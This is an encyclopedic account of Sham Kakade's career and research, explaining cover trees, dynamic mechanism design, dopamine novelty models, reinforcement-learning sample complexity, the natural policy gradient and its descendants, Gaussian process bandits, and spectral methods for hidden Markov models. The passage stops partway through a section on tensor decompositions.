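# Sham Kakade: Career and Research

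## From physics at Caltech to a chair at Harvard

Sham Kakade is an American computer scientist who works on the mathematical foundations of machine learning. He is a professor of computer science and statistics at Harvard University and co-director of its Kempner Institute, a research center for natural and artificial intelligence. He is best known for introducing the natural policy gradient, an update rule used in reinforcement learning, and for his work on bandit problems, for which he shared a Test of Time Award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. His recent research concerns deep learning and large language models.

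Much of Kakade's work consists of proofs about quantities such as how many samples or steps are enough for a machine-learning method to reach a given accuracy. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent trains a model by changing the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the model's error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of the data instead of the full set. A method's sample complexity is the amount of data it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

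### Education and posts

Kakade studied physics as an undergraduate at Caltech, where he worked on quantum computing with the physicist John Preskill. As he recounts in *Sham M. Kakade Bio*, he then took a PhD in computational neuroscience under Peter Dayan at University College London's Gatsby Unit, a research center for theoretical neuroscience and machine learning. His 2003 thesis was on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning. He then did a postdoc at the University of Pennsylvania with Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who works on the theory of learning.

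Dates for Kakade's next posts are scarce, but the bylines of papers supply some. By 2006 he was at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTI-Chicago), where he was an assistant professor. He then moved to the statistics department of the Wharton School, Penn's business school. In 2011 he was a program chair of the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). By 2013 he was at Microsoft Research New England. According to the Kempner Institute's *Sham Kakade* page, he was a principal research scientist both there and at Microsoft's New York City laboratory.

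Accounts differ on Kakade's rank at Wharton. L4DC's *Sham Kakade*, a speaker biography from a conference on learning and control, lists him as an associate professor, while some shorter summaries list him as an assistant professor at both Wharton and TTI-Chicago. Associate professor is probably right, because the conference biography gives a separate rank for each post and the summaries combine the two. dblp's bibliography entry, *Sham M. Kakade*, includes the Wharton job under his former affiliations as the University of Pennsylvania's Department of Statistics.

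Kakade then moved to the University of Washington, where he held the Washington Research Foundation Data Science Chair, with a joint appointment in computer science and statistics. He also co-founded the university's Algorithmic Foundations of Data Science Institute. In October 2021, the Harvard Statistics Department announced in *Professor Sham Kakade joins Harvard* (2021) that he would start on January 1, 2022.

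Sources differ on his title at Harvard. Kakade and the Kempner Institute both use Rampell Family Professor, while the engineering school's page, Harvard SEAS's *Sham Kakade*, and the Harvard Statistics Department's *Sham Kakade* both use Gordon McKay Professor. The Rampell chair is probably the newer title, since Kakade himself uses it.

### Students and postdocs

In *Sham M. Kakade Group*, Kakade lists five former postdocs and 25 former students and interns. Among the postdocs, Daniel Hsu went to Columbia, Ramya Korlakai Vinayak to the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Nikhil Vyas to OpenAI. The former students and interns who became professors include Rong Ge (Duke), Chi Jin (Princeton), Aaron Sidford (Stanford), Matus Telgarsky (New York University) and John Thickstun (Cornell). Ben Edelman took an AI safety fellowship at TechCongress, which places technologists with the US Congress.

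On the list, ten of the 25 have university posts, and eight of all 30 people are at Google or Google DeepMind. The list is undated, so these may not be their current jobs. It also includes both students and interns, so Kakade did not necessarily supervise the doctorate of everyone on it.

### Cover trees and the IBM award

In 2007 Kakade received IBM's Goldberg best paper award for contributions to fast nearest-neighbor search, according to L4DC. The paper was almost certainly *Cover Trees for Nearest Neighbor*, which Beygelzimer, Kakade and Langford (2006) presented at ICML, though this is an inference. Alina Beygelzimer worked at IBM at the time and won the same award for nearest-neighbor search, according to MLconf's *Alina Beygelzimer*. John Langford won it too, according to an author note at The Portobello Bookshop.

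The problem is to find, among n stored items, the one most similar to a new item. A program might label a photograph by finding the most similar photograph that already has a label. Brute force measures the distance from the new item to every stored item, which takes time proportional to n. If all the items lie at about the same distance from one another, no method does better, because ruling out one item gives no information about the rest. Most real data have more structure, and Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted a search that exploits it and needs only a way to measure distance.

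They measured structure by the expansion constant, c, the smallest number, at least 2, such that doubling the radius of any ball around a point multiplies the number of data points inside by at most c. For points spread evenly over a surface of dimension d, c is roughly 2ᵈ. But a single outlier can greatly increase c. In *Counterexamples expose gaps in the proof of time complexity for cover trees*, Elkin and Kurlin (2022) give the example of the whole numbers from 1 to m and the outlier 2m. A ball around the outlier with radius just under m contains one point, and doubling the radius includes them all, so c equals the number of points in the data set.

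A cover tree arranges the points in levels, coarse at the top and fine at the bottom, under three rules:

- A point that appears at one level appears at every level below it.
- Every point at level i − 1 has a parent at level i, less than 2ⁱ away.
- Any two points at level i are more than 2ⁱ apart.

To find the nearest neighbor of a new point, the algorithm works down from the root, keeping a set of candidates. At each step it replaces the candidates with their children, at level i − 1, and discards every child that is more than 2ⁱ farther from the new point than the closest child is. The limit on the distance between parent and child halves at each level, so everything below a child at level i − 1 lies within 2ⁱ⁻¹ + 2ⁱ⁻² + … = 2ⁱ of it. The nearest neighbor therefore cannot be below a discarded child.

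The cover tree's main advance over earlier structures was lower memory use. In a navigating net, its closest predecessor, each point has links to all nearby points one level up, and the memory needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. In a cover tree, each point has only one parent. The program also stores any stretch of the tree that contains only copies of the same point as a single node, so total memory is proportional to the number of points regardless of the data.

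Beygelzimer and colleagues stated that building the tree takes time of order c⁶ n log n and that a query takes time of order c¹² log n. Because query time grows with the logarithm of n, making the collection a thousand times larger adds only a fixed amount to the search. But for points spread evenly over a plane, c is about 4, which makes c¹² almost 17 million. Taken at face value, the bound for a million such points is more than 200 million steps, far worse than brute force. The practical case for cover trees therefore rested on experiments, in which searches ran one to several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than brute force on ordinary machine-learning data sets.

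The proof of the speed bounds contained a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues bounded the number of steps in a search by multiplying the length of the longest path from the root to the bottom of the tree by a factor for the number of candidates. Ryan Curtin pointed out in a 2015 PhD thesis that this can miss steps, because different branches may have their nodes at different levels and the search has to stop at all of those levels. Elkin and Kurlin confirmed this by constructing a tree with m branches of m points each, stacked so that no two branches share a level. With m = 100 there are 10,001 points and no path has more than 201 nodes, yet the search passes through all 10,000 levels. Later papers on related algorithms had repeated the argument.

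The mistake concerns only the running time, and a cover tree search still returns the true nearest neighbor. The proof of the time bounds is broken, but according to *A new compressed cover tree for k-nearest neighbour search* (2022), nobody knew whether the bounds themselves held. Elkin and Kurlin avoided the problem by changing the data structure. Their compressed cover tree contains each point exactly once. They give a construction time of order c¹⁰ n log n, a higher power of c than in the original claim. The algorithm appeared at ICML in 2023, as Kurlin notes in *Project Nearest Neighbors within a new area of Geometric Data Science*.

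Other researchers kept improving the method in practice. *Faster Cover Trees* introduced a simpler definition and an extra rule that speeds up queries. Together with other changes, these cut the number of distance computations by 10–50% on standard benchmarks and by 71% on a large bioinformatics data set.

### Selling to a buyer who is still learning

Kakade's other early honor came from a different field: in 2014 he received the Revenue Management and Pricing Section Prize of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. According to INFORMS's *Section Prize* page, the prize is for the best contribution to the science of pricing and revenue management, and the winners share $1,000. The page's list of past winners has no entry for 2014. *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism* is the paper that fits in subject and date. Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2013)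 published it in the society's journal *Operations Research*.

Mechanism design is the study of how to write the rules of a sale when buyers know things that the seller does not. Kakade and colleagues considered buyers whose private knowledge grows over time. Their main example is online advertising. A bookseller who advertises on a search engine knows from the start how much profit a sale brings, but learns only gradually what share of displayed ads leads to a sale. If the profit is $10 and the bookseller expects three sales per hundred displays, one display is worth 30 cents, and that value changes as results come in. The search engine sees neither the profit nor the bookseller's estimate.

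The result covers settings that Kakade and colleagues call separable. In these settings, the buyer's value is the product or sum of two parts, one that depends on what the buyer knew at the start and one that depends on what the buyer learned later. For example, the value could be profit per sale times the probability of a sale. The initial knowledge must also be statistically independent of the later information.

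With one buyer, the most profitable scheme is a menu of contracts. Each contract pairs an up-front fee with a fixed price per item, and a buyer who pays a larger fee gets a lower price. The price stays constant even if the seller knows that the buyer's valuation will rise over time.

A seller usually has to leave a buyer some gain, known as an information rent, in return for revealing private knowledge. Charging up front limits this rent because the buyer has only the first piece of that knowledge when the two sides sign the contract. The seller can charge in advance for the expected benefit of everything the buyer will learn later, and so pays a rent only on what the buyer already knew.

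With several buyers, the mechanism chooses the allocation in each period that maximizes a weighted version of their total benefit. Buyers who paid a higher fee at the start carry more weight and win more often. Buyers report their information every period and may correct earlier reports, which Kakade and colleagues needed to allow in order to prove that honest reporting remains a buyer's best choice in later periods. They also applied the scheme to bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the chosen option's reward, and found that the allocation rule there takes the simple form of an index.

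Kakade and colleagues give examples of settings without separability in which the seller cannot capture the whole rent on later information and their method of proof no longer yields an optimal mechanism. Even the bookseller could fall outside the theory, because a higher book price raises the profit per sale but probably lowers the chance of a sale. The initial knowledge and the later information would then no longer be independent.

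## Reinforcement learning: the thesis and the policy methods

Kakade published the natural policy gradient in 2001, while he was a PhD student in London. In the same few years he worked on a theory of dopamine with his supervisor, Peter Dayan, and wrote a thesis on how much data reinforcement learning needs. He also developed conservative policy iteration, which later influenced the widely used algorithm PPO.

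Most of this work describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process. The process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full amount. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from starting there and following the policy. The advantage of an action is how much more discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action once and then following the policy than from following the policy from the start.

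### Dopamine and novelty

In the 1990s Dayan and others proposed that dopamine cells in the midbrain signal errors in the prediction of reward. In their model, the error at each moment is the reward just received, plus the predicted future reward at the next moment, minus the predicted future reward now. Suppose a monkey hears a sound and then gets juice worth 2 units. Before the monkey learns the connection, the juice is unexpected, so the error when it arrives is 2. After learning, the prediction jumps from 0 to 2 at the sound, so the error occurs there and the juice produces none. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −2. Recordings from monkeys show the same pattern. The cells respond to the juice before learning and to the sound afterwards, and their activity dips when expected juice does not come.

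Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, addressed two of the anomalies in recordings of dopamine cells. In one experiment, a monkey faced two doors, one that always had food behind it and one that never did. The cells responded briefly even when the empty door opened, and then their activity fell below normal for about a tenth of a second. Kakade and Dayan suggested that for an instant the monkey cannot tell which door has opened. If the food is worth 2 and both doors are equally likely, the predicted reward first rises to 1. Once the monkey can tell which door it is, the prediction rises to 2 or drops to 0, and the drop produces the dip in activity.

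The other anomaly was novelty. Dopamine cells in a cat responded to new tones that never led to a reward, and again the response ended in a dip. Here Kakade and Dayan borrowed an idea from reinforcement learning, in which programmers add fictitious rewards, or bonuses, to make an agent explore. They considered two kinds:

- A novelty bonus adds to the reward itself. It makes new states attractive, but it can distort behavior if it does not fade quickly enough.
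- A shaping bonus adds to the predicted value of a new state. The agent gains the bonus on entering the state and loses it on leaving, so the total over a trial is zero and the best policy stays the same.

A shaping bonus should produce the dip on the first trial, while a novelty bonus should produce it only through learning. The cat recordings did not show the early trials clearly enough to decide between the two explanations. Kakade and Dayan also pointed out that a shaping bonus may lose its guarantee if it shrinks as the animal gets used to the stimulus.

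Later evidence supports the general idea. In the brain-imaging study *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best matched people's choices gave new stimuli a higher starting value. This bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine. But such imaging does not measure dopamine directly, and according to the review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, the exact role of dopamine in novelty is still open. A more recent model, in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, shows how a dopamine novelty signal could help the brain explore efficiently. Kakade and Dayan's account left out punishment, where the evidence on dopamine was mixed. They were exploring with Nathaniel Daw whether serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent.

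### How much data must an agent collect?

The last part of Kakade's thesis is also about exploration. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) asked how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully. The answer depends on how the agent gets its data, which ranges from the easiest case, a simulator that can start from any state, to the hardest, a single unbroken run of experience with no resets.

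Kakade needed a new definition for the hardest case, because an agent that starts out knowing nothing is bound to make mistakes. He fixed a planning horizon of T steps and defined the sample complexity of exploration as the number of steps at which the agent's expected reward over that horizon falls more than ε short of the best possible. This measures how often the agent acts badly in the states it visits, not which states it visits.

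A chain of states shows why exploration matters. Langford, Kakade's main collaborator on the thesis, compares it to a combination lock in his lecture *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*. In a chain of 20 states with two actions each, one action leads to the next state, the other leads back to the start, and only the right action in the last state earns a reward. An agent that acts at random has to make 20 correct choices in a row, which happens about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). An agent that remembers what each action did needs at most 210 moves to try every wrong action once and 20 more for the successful run, or 230 in total.

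When actions have random effects, trying an action once is not enough to learn what it does. Kakade analyzed a version of R-max, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. R-max counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there m times. It then plans as if every unknown state gave the maximum reward forever, which works much like a novelty bonus. The resulting plan either earns close to the best possible reward or has a probability of at least about ε of reaching an unknown state within T steps. With N states and A actions, the agent can visit unknown states at most mNA times before every state is known. Each visit takes about 1/ε attempts of up to T steps, so the agent wastes at most about mNAT/ε steps.

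The remaining question is how large m must be. Kakade's proof requires an accurate estimate of the probability of every next state, for which m has to be of order NT²/ε². Leaving out logarithmic factors, this gives the following bounds:

| Setting | Enough for R-max | Needed by any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects | N²AT³/ε³ | NAT/ε |
| No randomness | NAT | NAT |

The bounds do not depend on how long the agent runs. Kakade also removed the assumption in earlier guarantees for this setting that good policies settle into a steady pattern within a known time.

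The gap between the two bounds in the random case is large. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, N²A is 10 million and NA is 10,000. N²A is the number of probabilities in a complete model of the environment, so the question was whether an agent needs a complete model. A much cruder model was already known to be enough to plan well for a single problem. But R-max plans for a new problem each time a state becomes known, and there are 2ᴺ possible problems, one for each set of known states. When Kakade required the crude model to work for all of them, the bound again included the extra factor of N.

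According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a chronology of the field, Alexander Strehl, Lihong Li, Eric Wiewiora, John Langford and Michael Littman showed in 2006 that the dependence on states and actions can be reduced to NA. Their algorithm, delayed Q-learning, learns the values of actions without building a model.

Even NA is hopeless for a problem with an astronomical number of states. Langford concluded that theory needs different assumptions, since people solve very large problems every day. In much of his other work from this period, Kakade looked for guarantees that do not depend on the number of states.

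### The natural policy gradient

One way to handle a very large problem is to write the policy as a formula with a limited number of parameters and adjust them by gradient steps. The ordinary policy gradient method measures how much the average reward would rise with a small increase in each parameter, then changes each parameter in proportion. In *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), Kakade objected that the result depends on the parameters' units.

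Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and the average reward rises by 1 for each unit of θ. With a step size of 0.01, a gradient step adds 0.01 to θ. If we instead describe the same policy by φ = θ/10, the reward rises by 10 for each unit of φ, so the step adds 0.1 to φ, which adds 1 to θ. This step is 100 times larger than the first. With several parameters, a change of units can also alter the direction of the step.

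The gradient is supposed to be the direction of steepest improvement, meaning the most extra reward for a step of a given length. The ordinary version measures length in the parameters themselves. Kakade instead measured how much the action probabilities change, following earlier work by Shun-ichi Amari. The tool for this is the Fisher information matrix, F. To get the entry for two parameters, take the derivative of the logarithm of an action's probability with respect to each, multiply the two, and average over the states and actions that the policy produces. A small parameter change d then has squared length dᵀFd. If g is the ordinary gradient, the change that gains the most reward for a fixed length satisfies Fd ∝ g. The update is therefore

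θ ← θ + αF⁻¹g,

where α is the step size. In the example, F is 100 times larger for φ than for θ. Dividing by it cancels the effect of the units, and both descriptions lead to the same new policy.

Kakade also connected this update to policy iteration, which computes the value of every action and then switches to the best action in every state. Because large problems only allow these values to be approximated, Kakade used a weighted sum of the derivatives that appear in F. He showed that the weights with the smallest squared error are F⁻¹g, the natural gradient. A small step therefore multiplies each action's probability by roughly 1 plus α times its estimated value. For a common class of policies, an infinitely large step would put all the probability on the action with the highest estimate, as policy iteration does. The same step along the ordinary gradient would lead only to an action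 that is better than average.

The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster than the ordinary gradient in a problem with two states, where staying put earns 1 per step in the first state and 2 in the second. The agent starts out spending 80% of its time in the first state. With the ordinary gradient, it learns faster in the state where it spends more time, so it mostly learns to stay in the worse one. Its share of time in the better state fell as low as one in ten million before the policy recovered. The natural gradient avoids this by correcting for how often the agent visits each state.

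Kakade's hardest test was Tetris. The policy's inputs were the height of each column, the differences between neighboring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes. Policy iteration improved quickly but then got drastically worse, which neither Kakade nor the researchers who first reported it could explain. The ordinary gradient did poorly, even with several standard methods for speeding it up. The natural gradient improved steadily, somewhat more slowly than policy iteration but without the collapse. Kakade gave the scores only as curves, on a plot whose axes run to 100 iterations and 7,000 points. On a board half as high, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up, so at least there the natural gradient learned faster but did not end with a better result.

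### Conservative policy iteration

The collapse in Tetris points to a general problem. If the estimated values are off by at most e in any state, switching to the apparently best actions can lower the true value by up to 2γe/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 198 times the error. Gradient methods avoid this problem but may never begin to improve the policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, considered a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A random policy takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

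Their solution starts from an identity now called the performance difference lemma. With values scaled by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and the maximum reward R, it reads:

value of new policy − value of old policy = (average advantage) / (1 − γ)

The advantages of the new policy's actions are measured against the old policy and averaged over the states the new policy visits. One can prove the result by following the new policy and, at each step, adding and subtracting the old policy's value for the current state. Nearly all of these terms cancel, leaving the reward plus the change in predicted value at each step. This is the prediction error from the dopamine model, and its average is the advantage.

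The catch is that nobody knows which states the new policy will visit before trying it. Data from the old policy cover only the old policy's states. Kakade and Langford therefore changed the policy only slightly. If π is the old policy and π′ is a candidate that seems better, the update is

new policy = (1 − α)π + απ′.

At each step the agent follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. When α is small, the agent mostly stays in familiar states, and the advantage of π′ averaged over those states, G, is a good guide to the real improvement. Kakade and Langford proved that if G is positive, setting α = (1 − γ)G/(4R) raises the value by at least G²/(8R).

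The full algorithm repeats this update until no candidate offers a worthwhile advantage. It relies on a separate learning method to propose candidates whose average advantage is within ε of the best available. With high probability, every update improves the policy and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² proposals, regardless of the number of states.

The guaranteed policy updates are tiny, though. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and G = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the agent follows the better policy once in 400 steps and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The bound assumes the worst case, and Kakade suggested in the thesis searching in practice for a larger α that still improves the policy.

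### From TRPO to language models

John Schulman and colleagues built directly on this theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the algorithm TRPO. They extended the guarantee from mixtures of policies, which practitioners rarely use, to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions. Their bound replaces α with the distance between the old and new action probabilities.

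To allow larger steps, the practical version of TRPO departs from the theory and limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. For small changes this divergence is half of dᵀFd, so TRPO steps in nearly the same direction as the natural policy gradient. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the natural policy gradient as a special case of TRPO. The limit on average divergence was at first a rule of thumb, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a bound on how much a step within that limit can worsen the policy.

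The link to PPO is looser. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) starts with the objective from conservative policy iteration and labels it "CPI". For each action taken, this objective multiplies the estimated advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Maximizing it without a limit would change the policy too much, so PPO removes any incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. PPO keeps Kakade and Langford's objective and their caution about large changes, but not their proof. It has become one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

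PPO also links Kakade's work to language models, because developers used it to train chatbots on human ratings. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, a variant that keeps PPO's limit on the ratio but scores each answer against other answers to the same question. GRPO's objective goes back to Kakade and Langford, but their guarantee doesn't cover it. The connection is harder to trace for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers disclose little about the training algorithms.

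### The problem of coverage

A second weakness of conservative policy iteration is that the agent must be able to restart from a chosen distribution of states, and the quality of the final policy depends on that choice. Kakade and Langford bounded the gap between the final policy and the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ)² times a mismatch factor. This factor is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the agent restarts there.

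Suppose the best policy spends a tenth of its time in a state where the agent begins one in a thousand restarts. The mismatch factor is then at least 100, and at γ = 0.9 the gap could be as large as 20,000ε. With R = 1, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.00005, and at that level the limit on the number of proposals is about 29 billion. Kakade and Langford suggested choosing restart states using prior knowledge of where a good policy is likely to go.

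Kakade returned to the problem with Alekh Agarwal, Jason Lee and Gaurav Mahajan in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019; journal version 2021). They proved that when a policy has separate parameters for every state and action, policy gradient methods converge to the best policy overall. This is much stronger than a guarantee of small improvements, since a gradient method could in principle get stuck at a policy that no small change improves.

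A set of policies with fewer parameters, including those represented by neural networks, may not contain the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues gave guarantees for this case that depend on the average approximation error instead of the worst error in any state. They framed the problem as distribution shift, in which a model learns from one set of situations and has to perform in another. The guarantees still require the agent's data to cover what it needs to learn, and a condition number measures this coverage. Kakade also discusses this theory in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, a draft textbook written with Agarwal, Nan Jiang and Wen Sun.

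## Bandits, hidden structure and saddle points

Between London and Harvard, Kakade also studied problems where practitioners' methods often worked but had few guarantees. These included finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of resources to measure, fitting models with hidden variables, and running gradient descent on functions with flat spots that are not minima.

### Linear bandits

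A choice in a bandit problem has no effect on what happens next, unlike an action in a Markov decision process. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses over all rounds by not always choosing the best option. If 10,000 options are unrelated, the learner has to try every one.

In 2008 Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Kakade studied the case in which the average reward is a linear function of d known features, such as an advertisement's size and position. One trial then gives information about all the options. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret after T rounds grows at about d√T, however many options there are. With 10 features and a million rounds, that is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. This growth rate is close to the best any algorithm can achieve, according to *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), a paper Kakade wrote with Niranjan Srinivas,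 Andreas Krause and Matthias Seeger that appeared at ICML in 2010.

### Gaussian process bandits

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to drop the assumption of linearity. One of their examples is using battery-powered sensors to find the hottest place in a building, where every reading uses energy. Temperature is not a linear function of position, but nearby places tend to have similar temperatures.

A Gaussian process turns this kind of smoothness into predictions. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the values at any two points. Suppose every point starts with a predicted mean of 0 and an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1, and a nearly noiseless reading at one point gives 1.5. At a point whose correlation with the first is 0.8, the mean rises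 to 1.2 and the uncertainty falls to 0.6. A point uncorrelated with the first keeps its mean of 0 and uncertainty of 1.

The algorithm, GP-UCB, measures the point with the highest value of

predicted mean + √β × uncertainty.

With √β = 2, a point with mean 0.8 and uncertainty 0.4 scores 1.6, beating a point with mean 1.0 and uncertainty 0.1, which scores 1.2. A search that uses only the mean tends to get stuck at a minor peak, while one that uses only the uncertainty wastes measurements on places that are clearly cold.

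The proof requires β to be large enough that, with high probability, the true function always lies within √β standard deviations of the prediction. In the example, no point is then worth more than 1.6 and the chosen point is worth at least 0, so the chosen point falls short of the best one by at most 1.6. In general, the gap is at most 2√β times the standard deviation at the chosen point. A large gap is therefore possible only where the prediction was uncertain, and a measurement there provides a lot of information.

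To limit the total cost, Srinivas and colleagues used the maximum information gain, γ, which is the most that T measurements could reduce uncertainty about the function. Their bound is

regret ≤ √(CTβγ),

where C depends only on the noise. Information gain was already a standard measure in experimental design, but its maximum was new as a measure of how hard a function is to optimize. It takes the place of the number of features d in the linear bound, which would be infinite here.

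How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, γ grows only as a power of log T, so regret is close to √T. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and γ can then grow as a power of T. The theory assumes the kernel is known, and the version for continuous spaces excludes very jagged functions.

### The experiments and the Test of Time Award

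Srinivas and colleagues compared GP-UCB with two established rules, Expected Improvement and Most Probable Improvement, and with choosing by mean or uncertainty alone. They used three sets of data:

- **Synthetic functions:** 1,000 possible points and 1,000 rounds, averaged over 30 random functions.
- **Temperature:** 46 sensors at Intel Research Berkeley, averaged over 2,000 runs.
- **Traffic:** 357 sensors on a California highway, with the aim of finding the slowest stretch, averaged over 900 runs.

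GP-UCB and Expected Improvement did about equally well on the temperature data and clearly beat the other rules. On the other two data sets, Most Probable Improvement matched them. GP-UCB was therefore no better than the best existing rule, but it was the only one with a regret bound.

The theory also set β too high. For the synthetic test, its formula gives a √β of about 4.4 in the first round and 6.9 in the last. Dividing β by five, which lowers √β to between about 2 and 3, worked better.

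The paper won ICML's Test of Time Award ten years later. In its citation, ICML (2020) credited it with bringing together bandits, experimental design and Bayesian optimization, which uses such probabilistic models to search for a maximum. Committee members also pointed to its proof technique, which many later papers used, and to its influence on the search for hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training a model. In the Allen School's *Sham Kakade earns Test of Time Award at ICML 2020* (2020), Kakade says he was particularly excited by information gain as "a sharp characterization of the learning complexity".

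### Gaps in the regret bound

Srinivas and colleagues proved their bound for functions drawn at random from a known Gaussian process. They also proved one for a fixed function of limited complexity, but there β has to grow with γ, which makes the regret bound roughly γ√T. They stated that regret was sublinear in any dimension, meaning that the average loss per round falls to zero. For fixed functions and Matérn kernels, the bound does not always guarantee this, as Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) note in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*.

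Later work improved the bounds. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny proved that γ grows much more slowly for Matérn kernels than originally estimated. Whitehouse and colleagues then obtained sublinear regret for fixed functions by using the kernel's smoothness to set the algorithm's regularization, which controls how closely its predictions follow the data.

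The table gives the exponent of T in each bound, for d inputs and a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν. A bound with an exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

| Bound | Power of T | With d = 6, ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random function, Srinivas and colleagues | (ν + d(d+1)) / (2ν + d(d+1)) | 0.95 |
| Random function, with the γ of Vakili and colleagues | (ν + d) / (2ν + d) | 0.77 |
| Fixed function, γ√T with the same γ | 1/2 + d / (2ν + d) | 1.05 |
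| Fixed function, Whitehouse and colleagues | (ν + 2d) / (2ν + 2d) | 0.85 |
| Fixed function, limit for any algorithm | (ν + d) / (2ν + d) | 0.77 |

A more complicated algorithm, SupKernelUCB, reaches the limit in the last row up to logarithmic factors. For random functions, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) lowered the bound on GP-UCB's regret to about √T when the Matérn kernel is smooth enough.

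Part of the remaining gap comes from confidence intervals. When an algorithm chooses each point based on earlier results, the standard proof widens the intervals by a factor of about √γ. In *Open Problem* (2021), Vakili and others asked whether this is necessary. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that the widening is necessary for some kernels by constructing a kernel and a way of choosing points for which the error is that large. The question is still open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels.

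### Hidden Markov models

Kakade's work on latent variable models, which explain data using unobserved quantities, began with sequences. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each observation depends only on the current state. If the observations are words, the state might be the part of speech.

The usual way to fit such a model is expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing the hidden states and adjusting the parameters to fit the guess, but can get stuck at a poor solution. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no efficient method can work for every hidden Markov model. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, found a condition that excludes the hard cases and an algorithm that works under it without guessing the hidden states.

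Their algorithm first counts single observations, pairs and triples at the start of many sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table of pairs has 100 million entries. But the first word is related to the second only through the hidden state, so with 20 states the table is a combination of 20 patterns. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds them.

The triples show how a word in the middle changes the relation between the words on either side. The algorithm uses them to compute a small matrix Bₓ for each word x, here 20 by 20. To get the probability of a sentence, it multiplies the matrices of the words in order, with a fixed vector at each end.

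This works without knowledge of the hidden states because of a cancellation. The textbook formula multiplies matrices Aₓ built from the hidden probabilities. The new matrices satisfy Bₓ = SAₓS⁻¹ for some unknown matrix S. In the product

B₂B₁ = SA₂S⁻¹SA₁S⁻¹ = SA₂A₁S⁻¹,

the inner S⁻¹S disappears, and the vectors at the ends cancel the rest.

Hsu and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed for a total error of ε on sequences of length t grows roughly as t²/ε². The bound depends on the number of common words, not on the size of the whole vocabulary. It increases quickly as the hidden states become harder to tell apart. Halving the strength of the weakest pattern in the pair table makes one term of the bound sixteen times larger. Under a further condition, the error in predicting the next word stays bounded however long the sequence gets.

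The main assumption is that no hidden state's word probabilities are a mixture of other states'. The transition matrix must also have full rank, and every state must be possible at the start. The algorithm's predicted probabilities can fall below 0 or above 1, and it does not recover the hidden states' transition and word probabilities.

### Why pairs are not enough

Kakade worked with Animashree Anandkumar, Rong Ge, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky on a method for recovering the hidden parts themselves. They presented it in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (2012), which appeared in a journal in 2014. In the simplest case, each document in a collection has one hidden topic, and each topic has its own word probabilities.

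Pairs of words cannot always identify the topics. Consider two collections that use only the words "goal" and "vote":

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "goal" in the first topic | 70% (half the documents) | 90% (a fifth of the documents) |
| Share of "goal" in the second topic | 30% (half the documents) | 40% (four fifths of the documents) |
| Chance that one word is "goal" | 50% | 50% |
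| Chance that two words are both "goal" | 29% | 29% |
| Chance that three words are all "goal" | 18.5% | 19.7% |

The collections have different topics but identical statistics for single words and pairs. Only the triples tell them apart.

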